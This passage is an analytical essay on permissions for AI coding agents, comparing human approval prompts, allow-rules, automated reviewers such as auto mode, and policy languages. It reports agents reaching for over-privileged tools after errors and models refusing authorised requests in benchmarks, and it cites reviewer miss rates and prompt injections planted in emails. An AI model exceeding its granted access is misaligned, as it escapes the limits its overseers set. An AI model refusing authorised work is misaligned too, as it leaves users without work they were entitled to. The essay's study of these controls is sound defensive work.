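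This still takes some configuration. Auto mode at first trusts only the project the agent is working on, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic's configuration guide tells companies to list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust, and somebody has to update that list when the company moves its files. Users can also edit the more than twenty block rules and their exceptions. In Codex, automated review works on top of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so a company that wants the agent to reach a new folder without review still has to change the sandbox.

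When Anthropic launched auto mode, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, in which the agent proposes how to do a whole task. In March, Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

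The rate alone can't establish this. If 3% of commands deserve refusal, a perfectly careful person will approve 97%. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets, and boredom can't explain that rate. The comparison with plans doesn't establish it either, because a safe plan can still solve the wrong problem, whereas it is hard to object to a command that runs the tests. As with overrides of hospital alerts, somebody has to check individual decisions to find out how many were careless.

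Surveys give more direct evidence of habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and outside services but 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, so people seem to review riskier requests somewhat more closely.

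Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. Their sample is not representative, and people may misjudge how closely they read. Still, this is better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure, because the developers were describing how they decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and cautions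 against treating them as a preference.

### Allow-rules that permit almost anything

By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the typed commands that a person or an agent uses to run programs. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow every command for an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

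Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, but broad rules are common either way. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes one that permits nearly anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half of rule-writers, or roughly 24% of all active users, write such a rule, and the rest write only narrower ones.

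Broad permission rules are more likely to save time than narrow ones. Suppose a developer takes two minutes to write and test a rule, and eight seconds to answer a prompt. The rule then has to prevent 15 prompts before it saves any time. A rule for one exact command may never match that often, especially since a small variation in the command can stop it from matching. A rule for every Python command might prevent 15 prompts in a day. A developer who considers only time will therefore write the broad rule.

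People who work on agents for a living also grant broad permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its checks turned off. Because these users work at a company that builds agents, not knowing what the rules do is unlikely to be the main reason.

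Many users avoid writing permission rules. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off Claude Code's checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of those sessions may run inside a sandbox, where Anthropic says people should use this setting, so the share with no protection may be lower than 25%.

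Turning off checks has led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts. These users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts don't guarantee safety either, since 31 reports involved prompts that showed a command without making its effects clear. The counts don't show how dangerous either setting is, because they exclude sessions in which nothing went wrong.

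These records also contain little information about upkeep. Anthropic reports that the use of allow-rules is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but not how many rules each person has, how often people edit them, or whether anyone deletes them. Rule churn for agent permissions is therefore unknown. Deletions are probably rare, because an unneeded allow-rule, like unneeded staff access, causes no complaints.

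### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as these came up. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. The company published five of the counts in this table, including the total of 1,053, and the others follow from them:

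| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so on these commands the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

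The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read a command and a better chance of noticing that it doesn't belong. The testers' background also matters. Anthropic's post calls them testers, but the caption of the accompanying chart, reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them developers. If many of them had trouble reading shell commands, the low score reflects a lack of skill as well as attention.

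People did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the ones that went beyond their instructions. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven were for actions nobody had asked for. People have more reason to read every prompt when two in five deserve refusal than when one in 50 does. The overreaching actions in Yan's experiment were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people notice, and fewer, better-worded prompts might raise it a good deal.

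The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but it could also have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the switch. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that saw the dangerous command late may have included more fast clickers from the start.

The test was also fairly easy for the software, because the commands were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the agent's task. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the experiment, but in March it had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions. OpenAI's reviewer missed just under 10% of synthetic cases. Independent tests that used deliberately vague requests found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 81% for auto mode, and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based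 Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported 54% to 93% for three products.

A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100%. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate from the experiment, for people or for software. In its March account, it does report that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents its employees were using for ordinary work. So auto mode's high catch rate did not come from blocking nearly everything.

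There is good reason to distrust the exact figures, because Anthropic sells Claude Code, benefits when people let it run for longer, and published these results to justify a new default. The direction of the result is still believable, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. The experiment supports the claim that automated review is better at spotting obvious danger than a person clicking through prompts on somebody else's project, but it doesn't support replacing a careful reviewer. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

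Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers chose their own setting. If some switched to manual approval for risky work, manual approval would look worse even if the prompts helped.

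### Selection or effect

Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than others. Anthropic presents this as a benefit of auto mode but doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

An effect is possible because an agent that stops at a prompt does nothing until someone answers, while automated review can let it keep working through lunch or overnight. At the self-driving company Nuro, research agents work at night and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

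But when Anthropic published the figure, people used auto mode because they or their employer had turned it on, and keen users are more likely to turn it on. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users grant it more autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Keen and experienced users would probably submit more pull requests under any setting. If they would have submitted 20% more anyway, auto mode increased their output by only about 4%.

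*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft engineers who got access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. *What 24% More Merged PRs Tells Us About Rolling Out Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that adopting these agents was associated with 24% more completed pull requests. That is the gain from the whole agent, on top of the AI coding tools the engineers already had. A change in how people approve the agent's commands is unlikely to add another 24%.

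The Microsoft study also found that engineers who were already completing at least two pull requests a week were 31% more likely to keep using the agents. In another post, Vaughan (2026) reports a gain of 15% for engineers who used the agents three days a week and 50% for those who used them five days or more. Heavier use may cause higher output, but engineers with more code to write will also use an agent on more days.

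The change of default on 14 August allows a better comparison. From that date, subscribers who had never chosen a setting got auto mode whether or not they were keen on it. If their output then rose faster than that of people who had already chosen a different setting, enthusiasm for auto mode could not easily explain the difference. The 25% figure dates from the week before the change, and until somebody makes this comparison, selection could account for most of it.

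Pull requests are also a poor measure of labour saved, because a colleague usually has to review each one. Vaughan cites a 2025 study by the analytics company Faros AI in which teams that used AI tools heavily produced 98% more pull requests per developer, while the time spent reviewing them rose by 91%.

### Minutes spent on prompts

Anthropic writes that prompts ask developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day. It doesn't say how long each one takes. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. A developer might need three seconds for a familiar command and 20 for a complicated one. This table gives the minutes per day:

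| Prompts a day | 3 seconds each | 8 seconds each | 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 13 | 33 |
| 300 | 15 | 40 | 100 |

In the table, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day at eight seconds each spends 13 minutes a day on them, or about 49 hours over 220 working days. That is under 3% of an eight-hour day, and few companies would notice it. At 300 prompts and 20 seconds each, prompts take up a fifth of the day. If a developer with 100 prompts reads them more carefully, taking 20 seconds each instead of three, that adds 28 minutes a day, and the extra time helps only if a command turns out to be dangerous.

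The estimate leaves out the time it takes to get back to other work after an interruption, which may well be longer than the time spent on the prompt. It also leaves out the strain of supervising agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer handled the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a person. It approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found another way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. If each prompt takes eight seconds, the reviewer reduced the time people spent on prompts from 96 minutes to 24 seconds. The sandbox may have saved even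 more time, depending on how many of the 9,280 actions would have caused a prompt without it.

### Administrators' hours

Somebody has to maintain that sandbox, and the published accounts describe the work without reporting how long it takes. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists what the company configures for its own staff: web addresses that Codex may and may not reach, rules for particular commands with a written justification for each, and settings that can differ between teams. For upkeep, the company uses its logs to see how often the network restrictions block the agent or cause a prompt, and where the settings need adjusting.

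Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses an automated reviewer to check the agent's actions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. To test the reviewer, the company collected 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' work and added invented dangerous ones. When it changed its categories of risky behaviour, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set.

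A vendor can write general rules, such as a ban on sending passwords to strangers, once for all its customers. That spreads the effort over an enormous number of actions, which is the best reason to expect automated review to reduce the configuration burden. It is still worth each customer writing down what no vendor knows, such as which storage belongs to the company and whose files the agent may delete. When Yang and colleagues added a short statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked less legitimate work.

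Reports from customers give few details. Garner Health, a healthcare company, turned on auto mode for all 550 employees, and Anthropic says Garner no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving engineers to turn off the checks, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. Gomes and McPeak mention enterprise customers who previously had around 40% of their agents' actions blocked. None of these accounts says how many hours administrators spent before or after the change, and vendors chose all the examples. GitHub does not seem to have published approval rates for its agents, and the Microsoft study, which includes Copilot CLI, measured adoption and output.

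Automated review turns some of the reviewing work into a computing cost. In a forum post, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer complains that automated review accounted for a surprisingly large share of a month's 12,092 turns in Codex and OpenAI's related tools. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and team plans for the extra computing when it changed the default.

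Without data on administrators' hours, one can only calculate how many would be worthwhile. If 100 developers each answer 50 prompts a day at eight seconds per prompt, they spend a total of 11 hours a day, which is more than a full-time administrator works. A team of five spends 33 minutes, so an hour of administration a day would take more time than it could save, even if it eliminated every prompt. In the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks turned off, developers answer no prompts, so an administrator who sets up a sandbox or a list of trusted sites saves developers no time and only lowers the risk of damage.

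## AI agent permissions: tests of written and machine-generated policies

The best reason to expect agent permissions to need less upkeep than earlier rules is that language models can write, explain and revise the rules. Digital spent about a year training each person who maintained XCON, whereas a developer can now ask a model what a rule does and get a corrected version within seconds. Rule changes took the most time in the hypothetical office described earlier, which made 200 changes a year at four hours each. If a model cut each change to one hour, the net saving would rise from 550 hours a year to 1,150.

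### What products relied on in April 2026

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 academic papers and the public documentation of 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They sorted the ways of keeping an agent within its user's wishes into five categories:

| Method | What the user does | Products | Papers |
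|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Chooses which folders, sites or services the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Approvals | Allows or refuses single actions | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | Writes rules for the agent's behaviour | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of data the agent may rely on | 0 | 8 |
| Automated judgement of intent | Nothing, because a second model compares each action with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

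Wang and colleagues argue that none of the five both demands little of users and guarantees strong protection. Approvals protect well but wear people out. Scope settings need less attention, but they tend to grow because each "always allow" click widens them and only two products offered a way to narrow them. Software can exactly enforce a policy written in a formal language, but ordinary users can't write one. They can write a policy in plain English, but then its protection depends on the agent interpreting it and following it.

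These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements. The ratings for approvals are probably too high, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. The researchers also say that academics neglect the methods products use, but their own table doesn't support this, since 22 of the 35 papers it lists concern scope settings, approvals or written policies.

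Their count of zero for automated judgement was already doubtful in April 2026, because Anthropic had launched auto mode, which judges actions in this way, in March. Auto mode has since become the usual starting mode in Claude Code. In November, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* listed three exceptions: sessions started by a script, programs built with Anthropic's development kit, and the configuration for US health-privacy law.

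Wang and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that no product relies on a language model alone to decide what is safe. This claim is easier to defend because Claude Code also enforces any bans users have written and, after repeated blocks, requires a person's approval again.

Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the count, is that even a more capable model can't deduce a fact that nobody has recorded. For example, a user might tell an agent to delete old test data without mentioning that a colleague still needs one of the databases. A more capable model may be better at noticing when to ask, but it would still need somebody to answer.

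### A small policy

A phone app's permissions are fairly stable because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent may get a different task with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-sharing site. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, a person or a program has to revise the permissions. By then the agent has read text that strangers may have written, and that text could mislead a model that uses it to revise the permissions.

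A policy language states such limits in a form that a program can check before each action. In *AgentSpec* (2025), an early policy language, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the sum is above a threshold, the program asks the user to confirm.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a language that also keeps track of what the agent has already done. In their main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. These are the central lines, slightly shortened:

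| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `resolve target: Lookup() -> destination` | Takes Alice's address only from the company directory, so that an email can't substitute another |
| `flow allow publish { sensitivity: == Public }` | Lets only data marked as public leave the system |
| `origin report_body { producer: Sanitize }` | Requires the text to come from the program that removes private fields |
| `message.send(@target)` | Permits one message to that address |

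The program checks all four conditions before the message goes out. It counts the attempt as used even if the mail server fails, so the agent can't send the report twice by retrying.

The program can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. The researchers' first version lacked the third line, so the agent could have sent Alice any public text. When they replayed calls recorded during their tests, the first version let through five with the wrong origin. The new line rejects those five, but an attacker's text still passes if the agent first runs it through the program that removes private fields. Closing this gap takes another rule. The researchers designed the language and still missed a requirement in their own short example, so a busy administrator will probably miss some too.

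*ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses a different rule language, also notes that any rule engine that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be wrong if a rule is wrong or an exception is missing. The paper recommends mutation tests, which deliberately damage a rule to see whether the existing tests detect the change, and test cases by people who did not write the policy.

### When a wider permission blocks a task

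Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which loosening a policy breaks it. The policy lets an agent delete record B once and record A once, and lists the two permissions in that order. For each request, the program goes down the list and uses up the first permission that fits.

Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either record. This looks harmless, since the policy still permits each deletion on its own. But the results change when the agent makes two deletions:

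| The agent deletes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then B | Both succeed | The deletion of B fails, because A has used up the only permission that covers B |
| A, then A again | The second deletion fails | Both succeed |

The change blocks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one, and a developer who tests only the first sequence will notice neither error. XCON's maintainers could cause similar trouble by making one rule's conditions slightly too broad. A better method for choosing which permission to use up does not always help. If one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent starts with A, the program has to use up one of them before the agent requests B or C, and the wrong choice will block that request.

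The researchers' checker tests whether every sequence of actions allowed by the old policy will still work under the new one. Instead of trying each sequence, it tracks how much of each permission the agent has used under both policies and checks that whenever the old policy can cover the next action, the new one can too. Of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. It also approved a real change at Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its limit on free messages from five to ten.

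A check takes about a tenth of a second, far less time than a person would need to work through the sequences by hand. The checker could therefore save labour in *regression testing*, which means checking that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. However, the researchers wrote the 51 revisions themselves, so we don't know what share of real changes the checker could approve.

The checker also detects only one kind of mistake. If somebody raises the limit on messages to Alice from one to two, every old sequence still works, so the checker approves the change, although the agent can now send the report twice. A separate tool searches for forbidden sequences, but somebody has to define what is forbidden. That search takes less than a second for sequences of six events and about two and a half minutes for sequences of eight.

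### How accurately models write policies

Wang and colleagues cite an early result in which a language model wrote rules in AgentSpec's format with a recall of 70.96%, meaning that it missed about 29% of the necessary constraints. Missing rules are harder for reviewers to catch than wrong ones, because reviewers have to think of the missing rules themselves.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model chose exactly the same permissions as a person in 68.3% of 60 synthetic cases. Reviewers examined 20 disagreements and concluded that the person had been wrong in ten, which raised the match rate to 85.0%. The remaining errors were mostly permissions that the model wrongly refused (4.4%) rather than wrongly granted (0.2%). The higher match rate may overstate the model's accuracy, since a mistake it shared with the person would still count as agreement. But the person's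 errors show that a model can be useful for checking permissions even when a person writes them.

Yan had a model label 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do, such as send, delete or spend. Its full set of labels matched the human annotators' for 69% of the tools, and its main label matched for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that when leading models set permissions before a task in a benchmark called AuthBench, they both left out access the task needed and granted access it did not need.

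*Trident* (2026) tests machine-written policies as part of a complete system. An administrator first writes a *root policy* for all tasks, which might limit payments to $5,000 and to suppliers already on file. For each task, a language model then writes a narrower policy. The model receives the user's request, the root policy and the list of tools, but not the emails or files that the agent will read, so an attacker can't influence the rules by planting text in them. An ordinary program checks that the task's policy stays within the root policy, then checks every action. If an action breaks the task's policy but not the root policy, the program may prompt the user to approve it.

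Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. Before the agent opens the email, the model writes a policy that permits one payment to a supplier on file. If an attacker has added a new bank account to the email, the program blocks payment to that account. If the caterer asks for a second, legitimate fee, the user decides whether to pay it.

The researchers tested Trident with four models on 45 tasks, nearly all of which left part of the plan to an email or other document. Attackers had planted instructions in these documents. The table gives the range across the four models:

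| | No defence | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed under attack | 20–68% | 54–74% |
| Attacks that succeeded if the user approved everything | 13–68% | 3–5% |
| Attacks that succeeded if the user refused every request showing the attacker's action | – | 0% |
| Approval requests per task under attack | – | 0.91–1.25 |

These results favour automation. About one request per task is a light burden compared with the dozens of prompts a coding agent can produce, and even a user who approved everything would let few attacks through. Task completion was much lower, at 22–41%, on the 18 tasks where the actions to take depended on the document. The four models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose because the newest models resist such attacks too well for a defence to show any effect. Current models would probably complete more of the tasks.

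Trident's policies seldom stopped a task, partly because the researchers simulated a user who granted every request. A policy that was too narrow therefore led to a question for the user instead of a failed task. Only 6–9% of the requests showed an attacker's action, and most of the others were for actions that the task required. CaMeL, an earlier system that plans the whole task before reading any documents, could not ask the user in these tests. With GPT-4.1, it refused an action that had nothing to do with an attacker in 574 of 1,215 runs, and it completed the task in only 116.

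The researchers wrote Trident's root policies by hand. To test how much these policies helped, the researchers replaced them with generic ones that allowed all reading and required either the task's policy or the user to permit each change. Task completion under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and requests to the user rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per task. At eight seconds a request, the hand-written policies saved the user about 1.3 seconds per task. If they took ten hours to write, it would take about 28,000 tasks to save that much time. They mainly help by limiting the damage from a careless approval.

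Some products skip the checking program and give the written permissions to the agent's own model. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In one group of tests, models that could see where each instruction came from passed 91% of the cases that called for a refusal but carried out only 58% of the authorised requests. When the models also received other information about permissions, that share fell to 54%, partly because they misread the list of what they were allowed to do. Each authorised request that a model refuses becomes an exception for a person to handle.

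### Agents that take more access than they need

Administrators could grant broader permissions with less risk if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool for the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a benchmark of this behaviour and found that agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the benchmark's 544 scenarios on eight models in October.

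In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Any of six tools can do this. Three use the normal personnel process. The other three have far more power, such as the ability to write directly to the employee database or change every company directory with master credentials. Each normal tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second.

Models used a powerful tool before trying all the normal ones in between 1.5% of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 63.4% (Qwen3-30B, a small open model). Tool errors caused most of this early use. When every tool worked on the first try, Qwen3-30B used a powerful one in only 6.1% of scenarios.

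Parkinson and colleagues tried two cheap remedies. One was a short instruction to use the least access necessary and to retry after an error. The other was a label on each tool, giving its type of access and a score from 1 to 10 for its power. The table shows how often two of the larger models used a powerful tool:

| | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, before trying all normal tools | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
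| Qwen3.5-397B, at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2, before trying all normal tools | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2, at any point | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The labels alone mostly made Qwen3.5 try the normal tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. The instruction did more to reduce the use of powerful tools, and it takes about as little configuration as possible, since one paragraph covers every tool. But even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5 used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios, none of which required one. A company that uses such a model has to block the powerful tools to be sure the model won't use them.

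Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most restrained but completed only 20% of the tasks without guidance. It usually tried each normal tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves a person to finish the task.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the labels for all 3,264 tools in a single pass. An independent rater checked 150 of the tools and agreed with 82% of the access types. In most of the disagreements, the draft labeled a tool "write" when the rater thought it could "administer". On two small models, the labels kept most of their effect even when the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with random numbers, so drafts of this quality seem good enough for guidance. If software enforced the labels, however, each error would become a wrong permission.

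Newer models may do better, but the problem remained in the spring. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* summarises its result as substantial over-privilege.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes lending agents extra access for a limited time. Its example is an agent that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a classic token gives it about 40, of which 16 can write. Under the proposal, the agent would start with very little access and borrow more from a budget, and the borrowed access would expire automatically. This would automate the removal of old access, a task the General Services Administration neglected for its retired bots. Nobody has tested the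 proposal yet, and the agent's owner would still have to set the outer limits and review suggestions to make frequently borrowed access permanent.

### What people still have to do

Models can draft rules and correct their syntax, and checkers can run the regression tests. People still have to decide what is acceptable, check that the draft matches that decision, and answer for the consequences if it doesn't. In Field's hospital project, preparing the medical content took over half the hours, so if software had done all the rest, each alert would still have taken about five hours, down from ten. Models could also speed up the search for safe doses, although a doctor would still have to check them. Agent permissions need no medical research, but somebody has to know who needs access to what. This is why business managers did most of the set-up work when companies introduced role-based access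 control.

Yan tested whether people make such decisions in advance when writing the rule takes no effort. One group of participants set a rule for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They only had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act.

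These participants saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action. But their total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. They also blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond their instructions, by 20 percentage points. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The simulated day had only 18 actions, so the rules had little chance to save as much time as they took to set up. Over several months, they might well save time overall.

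Yan's experiment is unusual because it measured human time. Shivakumar and colleagues counted lines of code but did not study how easily developers can write the policies. *Trident* reports the number of approval requests but not how long a person would need to answer them. Answering a request to pay an invoice, for example, could require looking up the original order. Wang and colleagues ran no user studies. None of these papers reports how many hours it takes to change a rule with a model's help, the figure the invented office would need.

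Faster drafting may also leave people with more to read. A model can write 400 rules in minutes, but a person who spends two minutes checking each one needs over 13 hours. Trident writes a new policy for every task, so an administrator with 100 tasks a day would need more than three hours to read all the policies at the same rate. In practice, the administrator would probably read only the root policy and trust the program to keep each task's policy within it.
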